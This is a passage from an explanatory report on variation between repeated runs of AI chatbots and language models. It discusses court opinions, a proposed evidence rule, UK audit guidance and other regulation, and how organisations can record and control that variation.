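That reply is reasonable for a definition, but the legal study with 1,000 runs per task suggests that asking about the facts would have been a harder test. Thirty similar definitions do not show that the models would have given the same verdict on the robbery each time.

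### Three values for one investment

The other case concerned a family trust that owned a house on Cat Island in the Bahamas. The trustee, Susan Weber, kept the house until 2022. Her nephew Owen, for whom she managed the trust, argued that she should have sold the house much earlier. His expert witness, Charles Ranson, estimated the loss by assuming that she had sold it in 2004 and invested $250,000 in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund. He checked his calculations with the chatbot Microsoft Copilot. *Matter of Weber* (Schopf, 2024) records that Ranson could not recall what he had typed, say which sources Copilot had used or explain how it arrived at an output.

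Jonathan Schopf, a judge who handles wills and estates in Saratoga County, New York, then tried Copilot himself. He asked for the value of $250,000 invested in the fund from 31 December 2004 to 31 January 2021. On three court computers, Copilot gave $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. He accepted that the differences were not large, but wrote that "the fact there are variations at all" cast doubt on Copilot as a source of evidence.

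The highest figure is about $2,800, or 0.3 per cent, above the lowest. That difference would be trivial in a forecast, but this question was about the past, so it has one correct answer once the person asking has specified how to treat dividends, fees and taxes. Under any one set of assumptions, at least two of the three figures were wrong, so Schopf was justified in doubting Copilot as a calculator.

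However, the spread does not show how large the errors were, because even identical results could share a mistake. If all three calculations had left out a yearly fee of 0.2 per cent, each result would be about $30,000 too high, more than ten times the gap between the computers. A spreadsheet using the fund's historical prices and dividends would have been a better check than a fourth run.

Schopf also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and reliable, and whether its calculations were fit for use in court. It replied "you bet" to the question about reliability, but advised having experts verify anything important. Schopf took these replies as a sign that Copilot's developers recognise the need for human supervision. That may well be true, but the replies are not evidence that the investment figures were right or wrong, because a chatbot can produce the same reassurance or warning in either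 case.

Ranson's missing prompt was a bigger problem than the 0.3 per cent, because nobody could reconstruct his check without it. If the trustee's lawyers had had the prompt, they could have repeated his request, looked for omitted fees and asked him why he had worded it that way. Schopf's three runs used Schopf's own question, which may have differed from Ranson's in ways that affected the result.

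Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that the court should first examine it in a Frye hearing. New York courts use these hearings to decide whether the relevant field generally accepts an expert's method. Ranson insisted that his field accepted Copilot and similar tools for drafting expert reports, but he could not name a publication that supported him. Schopf contrasted this with a case in which New York's highest court had allowed software analysis of DNA. In that case, experts had explained the formulas and processes at a full hearing and pointed to peer-reviewed articles.

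### When a range of answers is informative

Neither judge's reasoning would work in the other's case. The three investment figures have a common core of roughly $950,000, but that amount could still be wrong. And if any variation were grounds for doubt, neither a chatbot nor a group of people could help with the meaning of a phrase, since no two people would define it in the same words.

A housing office faces both kinds of question. How many days passed between the tenant's email and the landlord's reply has one answer, which a caseworker can count on a calendar. Whether the delay was unreasonable is a matter of judgement, and differing answers may reveal considerations that a single run would have missed.

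Schopf's three runs were enough to prove that Copilot's calculation varies, since that takes only two different figures, but they are a poor guide to how widely it varies. If four independent runs give four different figures, each run has a one in four chance of having produced the highest and the same chance of having produced the lowest. The fourth therefore has a one in two chance of falling outside the range of the first three. After ten runs, the chance that the next falls outside the range is 2 in 11, or 18 per cent. More runs on the court's computers could easily have widened the $2,800 gap.

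As public records of variation, the opinions differ in how much they let a reader check:

| | *Deleon* | *Weber* |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Printed in full | Printed in full |
| Runs | Ten on each of three chatbots, in new chats | One on each of three computers |
| Model version | Named for each chatbot | Not given |
| Date of the runs | 9 August 2024 | Not given |
| Outputs | All 30 in full | Two exact figures and one approximate |

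Newsom's appendix gives readers a fuller record, which they can use to disagree with him. It includes the four answers about blocking a path, which his summary does not mention. Schopf gives only the final figures, so readers cannot tell whether the three calculations used different prices, dates or methods.

Two opinions cannot show how often chatbots' answers vary in legal work or how judges usually respond. Both judges wrote about variation because it had surprised or troubled them. A judge who asked only once, or got the same answer twice, would have had less reason to mention it. The experiments did not decide either case. Precedent settled Deleon's sentence, while Schopf had already found no proven breach of duty and had rejected Ranson's calculations partly because they began more than three years before the trust owned the house.

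Neither opinion mentions giving the parties a chance to respond to the judge's own runs. Deleon's lawyers might have suggested asking about the facts of the robbery, and the government's lawyers might have proposed a question about threats. Ranson might have pointed out an assumption missing from Schopf's prompt. If a judge intends to rely on repeated runs, the parties should see the prompt and outputs before the decision, as they would with evidence from a witness.

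### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

In American federal courts, expert testimony must meet the test in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party offering the testimony must show that, more likely than not, it will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. An expert who uses AI has to meet this test. It is less clear whether the test applies when a party offers an AI output without an expert, for instance through an employee who ran a facial recognition program but does not know how it works.

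The judges' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The original version would have applied the test in Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025) reports that the department also cast the only vote against publication in June, when the Standing Committee, which oversees the advisory committees, voted on the draft.

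The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records that two hearings and more than 70 written comments followed. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because existing rules already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues instead that the text would probably encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. Critics particularly feared that a rule for AI evidence presented without an expert would encourage lawyers not to use experts. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this".

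Roth's reply is persuasive, since a test for such evidence is stricter than no clear test. The American College of Trial Lawyers also endorsed the rule. Its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* explains that the aim was to stop parties from using AI to avoid the safeguards for human experts.

In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the committee's chair describes its response. Most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad, so the revised draft refers to artificial intelligence instead. The draft requires advance notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. Some commenters wanted AI-specific requirements instead of those in Rule 702. The report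 notes the drawback that AI evidence would then be subject to different rules depending on whether an expert testified.

Repeatability appears only in the draft's explanatory note, which lists matters that a court would usually consider, including what records the system keeps and "whether the output can be reproduced or audited". The note does not define "reproduced". All three of Newsom's chatbots would fail if it means identical text, but would do well if it means the same core definition. Allowing an audit instead helps, because a party can keep the prompt, model version and output even when no later run will match. Ranson's check with Copilot would fail both the reproduction test and the audit test.

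It is sensible to make repeatability one consideration among several, because a strict requirement would exclude accurate systems whose wording varies and accept systems that consistently repeat the same errors. The draft puts more weight on validation, which tests whether the outputs are right in circumstances like those of the case.

Nobody can cross-examine an AI system, but the note in Furman's report also suggests that the opposing party might challenge its conclusion by showing "prior inconsistencies", much as lawyers do with a person whose out-of-court statement is in evidence. A lawyer could send the same prompt ten times and show the jury the answers that conflict. The other side would need to see every answer, because presenting only the two worst out of a hundred would give a false impression.

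On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for further comment until experts in technology and law had examined it. Overley (2026) reports in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* that the committee also wanted to study a survey of nearly 1,000 judges. The Standing Committee's papers for 3 and 4 June listed the rule for information only, with no request for a vote. The next step was a symposium, which Lexvisio dates to 15 October. According to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a paper from the lawyers' group LCJ, the symposium was to consider whether the rule was needed.

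Law360's undated article *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, no version of the rule could take effect in federal courts for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (May 2026).

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes another way to close the gap. In an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If a person had made the accusation, the officer generally could not repeat it, because it would be hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to AI statements and use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit. The advisory committee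 doubts that hearsay law fits, since its remedy is cross-examination. But hearsay law also lets a party discredit an absent speaker with the speaker's inconsistent statements, so under Bellin's proposal a defendant could presumably respond with other runs in which ChatGPT named somebody else.

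## What audit guidance requires and what organisations report doing

Courts usually examine an AI output after somebody has disputed it, but regulators can ask for checks before anyone relies on it. Some of regulators' most specific guidance concerns financial auditors, who check whether a company's accounts contain significant errors. There is much less evidence of what firms actually do than guidance on what they should do, and that evidence has to come from inspections, interviews and surveys.

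### Varying outputs in the UK guidance

In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) supervises the firms that audit listed companies, banks and some insurers. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is mainly for the technical teams that build AI tools for auditors. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, calls it a world first for audit regulators in its article *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026). The guidance explains how existing auditing standards apply to AI and, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft points out, creates no new ones.

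The FRC describes three risks to the quality of an audit:

- **Deficient output.** The tool produces something wrong or incomplete.
- **Misused output.** The output is sound, but the auditor misreads it or uses it for the wrong purpose. For example, a tool might summarise only the lease clauses in a set of contracts, and the auditor might take this for a summary of everything in them.
- **Non-compliant methodology.** The audit firm's own procedures allow a use of AI that falls short of auditing standards, even if the output is sound and the auditor follows the procedures.

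The FRC treats run-to-run variation as a form of deficient output. It lists five defects in language model output: hallucinations, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. Inconsistencies include information that is "inconsistent with prior outputs without justification". A new summary that attributes a delay to a different party would count, but rewording alone would not, because the information is the same. It is less clear whether "prior outputs" includes earlier runs in fresh sessions or only earlier answers in the same conversation.

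The FRC traces these defects to four limitations of language models: they have no real understanding of meaning, they depend on their training data, they can learn only a limited number of patterns, and they can process only a limited amount of text at once. The list omits the random draw that selects each word, although the FRC elsewhere calls the models "inherently probabilistic" and notes that temperature affects how predictable they are. A developer who relied only on the list might increase the amount of text a model can process and expect its answers to stop varying.

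The FRC groups ways to reduce the risk of deficient output under system design, certification (the firm's process for approving a tool), staff education and governance, and human review. It lets firms judge how to balance them. For instance, a tool that does consistently well in tests may need less human review, but central tests provide less assurance if auditors write their own prompts.

The FRC discusses repeated runs under system design. Where appropriate, a firm can have one model attempt a task several times, then have a person or a language model pick the best attempt or combine them. The FRC says that this makes the result less sensitive to chance, and that using different models reduces the risk further. However, this aims to improve the output, and the auditor may never learn that the attempts disagreed, since a merged text can hide a conflict. To make the disagreement visible,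 the firm would also have to keep the separate attempts and show where they conflict.

On certification, the FRC says it is important to test that a tool "consistently produces outputs that are appropriate for the intended purpose". It suggests testing a diverse range of cases, including ordinary cases, unusual cases and cases that probe known weaknesses. It doesn't specify how many times to run each case, so a firm could test the tool once on each of 100 contracts. That would give a fair estimate of the overall error rate, but it would not show which errors the tool would repeat on every run and which it would make only occasionally.

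The FRC suggests that firms monitor the quality and consistency of a tool's outputs after its release. A firm might recertify a tool if an update materially changes its performance, if problems appear or after a certain time. It might also restrict how auditors use a tool if tests show that its performance is sensitive to the prompt or settings. A firm can detect such sensitivity only by trying several prompts and settings, so the FRC comes close to asking firms to measure variation in outputs, though not variation between identical requests.

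### Two examples from the guidance

The FRC illustrates its advice with an imaginary firm that builds two tools. One summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings. It summarises each meeting separately, looks for themes across all of them and combines the results, citing the original passages. The auditor must also read the minutes, and must look more closely at the cited passages if the summary conflicts with what they know about the company or affects their assessment of risk.

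Variation between runs is less dangerous when an auditor reads the minutes, because the auditor can catch a mistake whether or not another run would have repeated it. The imaginary firm considered a more complex tool that might have made reading the minutes unnecessary, but it doubted that current models could consistently produce good enough summaries.

The other tool selects contracts for an auditor to examine for errors in reported revenue. A language model extracts signs of risk from each contract. Some signs are unambiguous, such as a refund clause, and others require judgement, such as whether a customer gains control of the goods gradually. A separate program converts these signs into a score, and the auditor tests the contracts that score above a threshold. Nobody routinely checks how the tool classified each contract.

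A small variation in the model's judgements could remove a contract from the sample. Suppose the threshold is 10, and a contract scores 11 if the model judges one clause to be risky and 8 if it does not. If the model judges the clause risky in four runs out of five, the contract will drop out of the sample one time in five, and the auditor would then have no particular reason to open it.

The imaginary firm tests each prompt and the whole tool on varied contracts, tells auditors to watch for signs that the tool has missed risky ones, and instructs the model to ask a person when it is unsure. This last safeguard depends on the model's report of its confidence, which benchmark tests found to be unstable. A more direct safeguard would be to score each contract near the threshold several times and send the auditor any whose score crosses it.

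### What goes on the audit file

The audit file is the record that lets another experienced auditor understand the work behind an audit opinion. The FRC's *AI in audit* (June 2025) sets out what firms should record there and what they can keep centrally. The central record covers what the tool does, when auditors should use it, which versions the firm has approved and why the firm is confident that it works. For a tool that helps assess risk or obtain evidence, the file may also need to record the version of the tool and model, any changes to the settings, the data or prompts that the team entered, and how the team used the output.

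This is more than the expert witness in *Weber* could provide, since he could not recall what he had typed into Copilot. But if a team has run a tool several times, the FRC lets the team use its professional judgement to decide whether to document the key aspects of each run or "of the final instance only".

There are good reasons for this discretion. A team may have rerun the tool because it had uploaded the wrong file. The FRC also warns that excessive record-keeping takes time away from work that would improve the audit more. A team that checks every output against the sources cited may need to record less about the tool.

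However, a file that contains only the final run can hide disagreement between runs. If a tool flags a contract as risky in 80 per cent of runs, an auditor who keeps running it until the flag disappears has a 67 per cent chance of succeeding within five runs (1 − 0.8⁵). The file could then show only the reassuring result. This would be poor professional judgement, but someone who had only the file could not detect it. ISA (UK) 230, the general standard on audit documentation, provides some protection because it requires auditors to record how they dealt with information that contradicts their final conclusion on a significant matter. A conflicting run could arguably count as such information.

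Two other provisions may allow variation to go unrecorded. Chatbots that answer questions about a firm's methods, and tools that draft documents, may not need to appear on the audit file. If an outside supplier updates a tool continuously without version numbers, the firm has to document how it ensures that the tool remains suitable, but the FRC does not prescribe a method. The firm could, for example, repeat a fixed set of requests at regular intervals.

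A firm must also be able to retrieve what it has recorded. Clyde & Co's *Financial Reporting Council Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary of the regulator's review, reports that the FRC wants firms' data retention policies to cover the use of AI as well as email and messaging. The FRC had received inaccurate or incomplete information from firms, including material with missing metadata (such as a file's creation date). Without metadata, it could be impossible to tell which model version or settings produced an AI output.

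### How the profession responded

ICAEW asked several specialists about the March 2026 guidance. Daniel Clark, who chairs the board of ICAEW's technology faculty, found the three categories of risk useful but was disappointed that automation bias, the tendency to believe what a machine produces, received only one paragraph.

Clark's complaint is largely fair. The FRC mentions automation bias in several places, but mostly it tells firms to make staff aware of the problem without explaining how to reduce it. Its most practical suggestion is that a reviewer might form an independent view and compare the output with it. For example, an auditor could list the main risks in a company's accounts without help from the tool. Experiments on reviewers suggest doing this before seeing the AI's list.

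Clark also wanted advice on working with suppliers, because most AI tools in auditing are features added to existing products. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and technology, said that smaller firms lack the specialist teams the guidance assumes and depend heavily on outside providers. This can make variation harder for them to measure. A large firm that has built its own tool can rerun it thousands of times and examine each step, while a small firm may have only a button in its accounting software and no access to the prompt behind it.

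Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the audit firm RSM UK, who sat on the working group that contributed to the guidance, told ICAEW that no firm can guarantee the exact output it needs every time because there are so many possible inputs. Another reason is that a model can give different answers to the same input. His proposed remedy, which suits both problems, is to let the language model take in the information and build a rules-based tool to analyse the data.

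The FRC's later guidance, published in November, covers how firms can remain independent when they use technology such as AI (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*).

### Banking guidance, NIST and the EU AI Act

American bank regulators have for now excluded generative and agentic AI from their main guidance on models, calling the technology "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced the new guidance in April. The OCC issued the guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to replace principles from 2011. It covers how banks develop, test, monitor and govern the quantitative models they use, for example by comparing a model's results with actual outcomes.

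The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it does cover, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They also planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. Such a request collects views and evidence but imposes no duty to test or record outputs. A bank can still choose to apply the principles to a language model, and other record-keeping laws still apply.

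The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published the final version of its *Generative AI Profile*, a voluntary list of risks and suggested actions, in July 2024. The profile uses "confabulation" for false content that a system presents confidently. The term also covers outputs that contradict earlier statements in the same context, but contradictions between separate sessions do not clearly fit. The profile also advises against judging a system's performance from narrow or anecdotal tests. This is a good reason not to rely on one run, but the profile does not specify how many runs to use.

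The EU AI Act (2024) is law, but its main duties on logs, oversight and accuracy apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. These systems must be able to record events automatically, and organisations that use them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias and override the system.

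The Act also requires systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently in that respect throughout their lifetime. This seems to refer to steady performance over time. A system that was right 90 per cent of the time every month could meet the requirement even if it got different cases wrong from run to run.

The 2024 text applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Organisations should check the Act as amended before relying on the original date.

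| Document | Legal force | Does it ask for repeated runs? | Would a log of single outputs be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK guidance on AI tools in audit | Explains existing standards | Only as an optional way to improve an output | Not alone, because firms should also test their tools, but each test case could have one run |
| UK guidance on documenting AI in audit | Explains existing standards | No | Often, if the log also covers prompts, versions and how the team used the output |
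| US guidance on model risk | Not enforceable | No, since generative AI is out of scope | It asks for no log of generative AI |
| NIST *Generative AI Profile* | Voluntary | It sets no number | It imposes no duty to keep a log |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding once the duties apply | Not explicitly | Possibly for the duty to keep logs, but not for the duties on accuracy and oversight |

### What inspections have found

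The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025), which covered BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC, is the best evidence on how large audit firms approve their tools. All six firms tested whether a tool worked as intended and gave reliable outputs, for example by comparing its output with the result they expected. None formally measured how its tools affected audit quality. When firms monitored tools, they mainly counted how many teams used them, typically to manage software licences.

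Only two firms' approval forms had a place for a tool's limitations, although others said they covered these in training or guidance. Firms usually reapproved a tool only after it changed, and they often relied on the person responsible for the tool to notice the change. One firm required a new approval at least every three years. That is a sensible safeguard for stable software, but a supplier can change a language model many times in three years without telling its users.

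The review gives little information about generative AI in current audits, because its evidence is old. The FRC requested information from the firms in April 2024 and met them that summer. At that time, the firms were using generative AI only in assistants such as chatbots, not in tools for assessing risk or gathering audit evidence. They acknowledged that their approval processes might not address the new risks from AI and said they planned to change those processes. The findings are therefore best treated as a baseline from before the guidance existed. Much of the evidence also came from the firms' own answers and policy documents, though the FRC followed the approval process for a small sample of tools.

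The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) covers inspections of 116 completed audits, 103 of them by the six largest firms. Inspectors judged that 79 per cent needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as the year before. Three needed significant improvements, down from ten. The FRC calls consistency the central challenge for firms, by which it means consistent quality from one audit to another rather than consistent AI outputs.

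Some causes of poor audits are nevertheless relevant to AI, including too much reliance on the previous year's work, a tendency to favour evidence that confirms what the auditor already believes, and senior reviewers becoming involved too late. A firm that relies on human review to catch faulty AI outputs is therefore using a safeguard that sometimes fails even without AI. The inspection grades don't measure how well review works for AI outputs in particular. Inspectors concentrate on areas such as revenue and impairment (a fall in the value of a company's assets), and an audit can earn a good grade whether or not anyone ran its AI tools more than once.

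### What practitioners say

Interviews can reveal everyday habits that policies and inspection grades leave out. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 about software engineering rather than auditing. The practitioners worked in fields such as defence, banking, telecommunications and government.

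Several practitioners said that a trustworthy system must be repeatable. An architect of defence surveillance systems said people will stop using a system if they ask the same question twice and "something completely different happens". He could accept changes in wording if the facts were correct. His organisation therefore keeps the data in a conventional, predictable part of the system and uses the language model only to interpret it.

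The practitioners described many kinds of checks, including human approval, comparison with known answers, automated quality gates and review by a second model. These can all catch errors, but an organisation can run each of them on a single output. A practitioner at an educational technology company said constant validation was needed, but the company had not yet made it systematic.

The defence architect suggested that agents could "just iterate 100 times" until they came within a set margin of error. This is reasonable if a separate test determines which answers are acceptable, as it might for software that must pass a known set of checks. Without such a test, it has the same weakness as asking for new summaries of a complaint until one suits the office. In either case, the number of failed attempts is useful information about the system's reliability, and an organisation that saves only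 the successful attempt loses that information.

The interviews also show that practice can differ from policy within one organisation. A retail bank required human involvement in all its AI systems, but its engineering lead described poor traceability as a significant issue because staff copied AI-generated text into their work without recording where it came from. At a government digital service, about 94 per cent of development staff used generative AI daily while managers were still writing the rules.

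These accounts show what can happen but not how common it is. The researchers deliberately chose experienced people from varied fields, partly through their own professional networks, and most interviewees described their own organisations. The researchers used language models to help summarise the interviews, but checked the summaries and took quotations directly from the transcripts.

Surveys of adoption cover more organisations in less detail. *FRC study finds cautious, uneven use of AI in UK corporate reporting* (Umesh, July 2026) describes research commissioned by the FRC, which found that companies were using AI more in their reporting but that uptake was uneven. The research covers the companies that prepare accounts, not their auditors, and the number using AI does not show how many check whether its answers change.

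### What AI developers test

AI developers also audit their own models before release. *Teaching Parrots to See Red* (Shieh and Monroe-White, 2025) reviewed ten public self-audits by OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The review covered only tests for social bias and discrimination, and found 23. Fourteen used public benchmarks, and 17 relied to some extent on assuming a hostile user, trying to provoke a biased response or starting from openly harmful material.

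Shieh and Monroe-White argue that such tests miss harm to people who make ordinary requests. They cite a study in which a model wrote CVs for people with different names and gave women less work experience than men. Like stereotypes in generated images, this pattern is visible only across many outputs. A self-audit that only checks whether a model refuses to write offensive jokes would not detect it.

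The review covers older models, including GPT-4 and early versions of Gemini, so it does not describe what developers test now. It also deals only with bias, so it provides little information about run-to-run variation. But it shows that an organisation can publish a long list of tests and still leave out the most common uses of its product.

### The gap between policy and practice

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* says that the guidance was intended to codify good practice the regulator had already seen, and that representatives of eight audit firms took part in the working group behind it. Some firms therefore probably do much of what the guidance describes, including testing tools on varied cases. The factsheet doesn't show how many, and it lists current and potential uses of AI together, so a reader cannot tell which tools are already in use.

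Policy on repeated runs requires so little that it is not far ahead of practice. There is a wider gap between general advice on consistency and published evidence that anyone has measured it. Firms may be running repeated tests without publishing the results, but without that evidence outsiders cannot yet compare firms on this point or tell whether the guidance has changed what they do.

Self-reports are especially weak evidence about human review. A manager can truthfully report that a person approves every output without knowing how carefully that person reads it. For example, the students who audited a shopping chatbot submitted nearly all their AI-drafted reports unchanged. Managers may also be unaware of tools that staff use without permission, or of answers that staff discard before saving the one they prefer.

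An inspector could check for discarded answers by comparing the software's usage log with the audit file. If the log shows six runs on a contract and the file contains one, the inspector can ask what the other five produced and why the team left them out. The team may have an innocent explanation, such as a corrected upload. This check works only if the firm has logged every run, and the inspector can verify the team's explanation only if the firm has also kept the outputs.

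## Keeping records of variation and using them to set controls

An organisation that keeps every run can also use them to study its own work. A precedent is the noise audit, in which an organisation gives the same cases to several employees and measures how far their judgements differ. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in their book *Noise*. The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* defines noise as unwanted variability, such as an insurance premium that depends on which underwriter prices the policy.

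### What an insurance company learned about its underwriters

Kahneman asked each underwriter in a group at a large insurance company to price the same realistic cases. He recalls 50 underwriters in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), while Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* gives the number as 48 and the year as 2015. To compare two underwriters, he divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. For example, premiums of $8,000 and $14,000 differ by $6,000 and average $11,000, which gives a difference of 55 per cent.

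strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the same figure as the median difference for the whole group. Claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, differed by 43 per cent on identical claims. The company's executives had expected about 10 per cent. When 828 senior executives in many industries were asked how much expert judgements vary, their median answer was also 10 per cent.

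A housing office could borrow two features of this method. First, it doesn't require a known correct answer, because two premiums for the same policy can be compared without knowing what the premium should be. Second, it starts by asking managers to predict how much the results will vary. An office that has written down "we expect one summary in fifty to change" will find it harder to dismiss a result of one in seven.

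Repeated runs of one model are not a close equivalent of Kahneman's noise audit, because he compared different underwriters, not one underwriter on different days. For a closer equivalent, the office would ask ten caseworkers to summarise the same complaint with the tool, each in their own words and with their usual settings. Both repeated runs and noise audits miss any mistake that all the results share.

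### What to write down

A variation record is an organisation's log of repeated runs. The table shows what the office might enter for the tenant's complaint about the leak.

| Field | What it should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Exact wording, any standing instructions, and whether each run had a fresh session | "Summarise this complaint and say who caused the delay"; five fresh sessions |
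| Source documents | Every file the model received, in the version it received | Tenant's email of 3 March |
| Model version | Name requested, name returned, and the service that supplied it | Both names, and the cloud platform |
| Settings | Every setting sent, with "unknown" for undisclosed defaults | No temperature sent; default unknown |
| Date | Time of each run | 9 June, 10:02 to 10:04 |
| Outputs | Full text of every run, including failed and discarded ones | Five summaries |
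| Measured differences | The matching rule and the result | Party at fault: four to one |
| Reviewer's decision | Who decided, what they checked and why | Rejected the fifth summary; the email says the leak began on 2 March |
| Challenge | Who objected, on what grounds, and the outcome | Tenant pointed out that the summary omitted the carpet; manager reopened the claim |

Researchers have already worked out much of the technical part of recording variation. Coqueret and colleagues propose a reporting standard for articles and the data and code published with them, along with guidance for journals' data editors. They treat each output as a draw from a distribution instead of a fixed measurement. To trace how variation affects later results, they classify the sentiment of company filings and use those classifications in a regression. Variation in a summary can likewise affect a decision, so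 an office has reason to link each summary to the decision that relied on it.

GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for research that uses language models, covers the model version, date of access, settings, number of runs, exact prompts, system-wide instructions and whether the session kept information from earlier exchanges. Such details are often missing from published work. In *ReproEvalCard*, Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) examined 55 papers on systems that chain several model steps together. Three quarters lacked controls on randomness, and 61 per cent lacked a trace of the intermediate steps.

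Recording a model's name does not always identify its version. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) gives a careful record of 200 requests to each of six services between 09:05 and 09:08 on 1 September. It lists the model name in each request and the name that came back, and marks the providers' default settings as unknown. But for one service both names were "mistral-large-latest", so anyone who reads the record after the next update will be unable to tell which version was used.

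Variation can also depend on which service supplies the model. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment*, asked seven commercial models whether documents about medical devices met particular requirements. Each model was available through two services, and Suzuki sent each request five times a day on two consecutive days. On the first day, Claude Haiku 4.5 cited different passages between runs for 11 of 70 requests through Anthropic's service but for only one through Amazon's, with the same version and settings. An office that recorded only "Claude Haiku 4.5" would not know which of these two systems it had tested.

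The outputs are the most important field for an organisation to keep. In the presentation *Reproducibility in an AI World*, Vilhuber advises researchers to preserve both the tuned model and the data it produced. Users of a commercial service cannot preserve the model, so they can keep only the data. A recorded seed is no substitute for the outputs. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on software that checks AI-written clinical notes, refers anyone repeating the work to the stored outputs, because a new run should reproduce the verdicts and rates but not the text.

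Organisations also need a rule for how to count failed runs. When 39 responses reached the length limit without a usable answer, Suzuki counted them as different in every field. Leaving them out would have made the models that produced them look more consistent than they were.

### A log that stores fingerprints

Some tools keep a fingerprint of each text instead of the text itself. They make it with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and in practice changing even one comma gives a different one. Nobody can reconstruct a long text from its string.

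Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a log of model requests into a tool that uses language models to look for hazards in systems such as automatic brakes and infusion pumps. For every request, the tool adds a line with the time, the step of the analysis, the model, the temperature, the seed, any error, and the hash and length of both the prompt and the response. A separate file for each analysis holds the software version and hashes of the system description and the standing instructions. If somebody edits the instructions between two analyses, their hashes will differ. The tool stores the full text only if the user asks for it.

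The tool also runs eight automatic checks for faults such as vague wording or standards it cannot verify. If a check finds an error, the engineer can still read the draft, but the tool will not produce a PDF or send an email until the engineer fixes the error or types a reason for overriding the check. The tool records that reason word for word. A housing office could apply the same rule to summaries whose runs conflict. The caseworker would see them, but could not pass one to a decision-maker without resolving the conflict or giving a reason.

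The hashes that Tetteh and colleagues describe prove what went in and what came out. If a landlord produces a summary and says it is the one the office relied on, the office can hash it and compare the result with the recorded hash. Tetteh and colleagues do not promise that a second run will give the same text, since providers may not honour the seed.

Hashes alone, though, are nearly useless for studying variation, because two summaries will have different hashes whether they differ by a single comma or blame different parties. The office would need to store at least the conclusion next to each hash. Hashes also don't protect very short answers. If the whole output was either "landlord" or "tenant", anyone could hash both words and see which one matches.

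Tetteh and colleagues' experience shows why an organisation should keep every run. In an early trial, the tool seemed to identify all eight hazards of AI tools they were looking for only when given their strongest set of instructions. The effect disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings, and two more repetitions with other seeds confirmed that most of the differences between instructions were noise. They reported that the early result had not held up. Someone who had saved only the first trial would have had no reason to question its striking result.

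### From test cases to controls

Once it has a record, the office can decide how closely people need to check each kind of work. It starts by choosing two sets of test cases. A random sample of ordinary complaints shows how often conclusions change in daily use, and a set of difficult or high-stakes complaints shows where the system fails. The office should report the two separately, because a set chosen for its difficulty will exaggerate the overall rate. It should also decide in advance how to select the cases. Suzuki took pairs of device and requirement at regular intervals from an ordered list, which prevented the selection of convenient ones.

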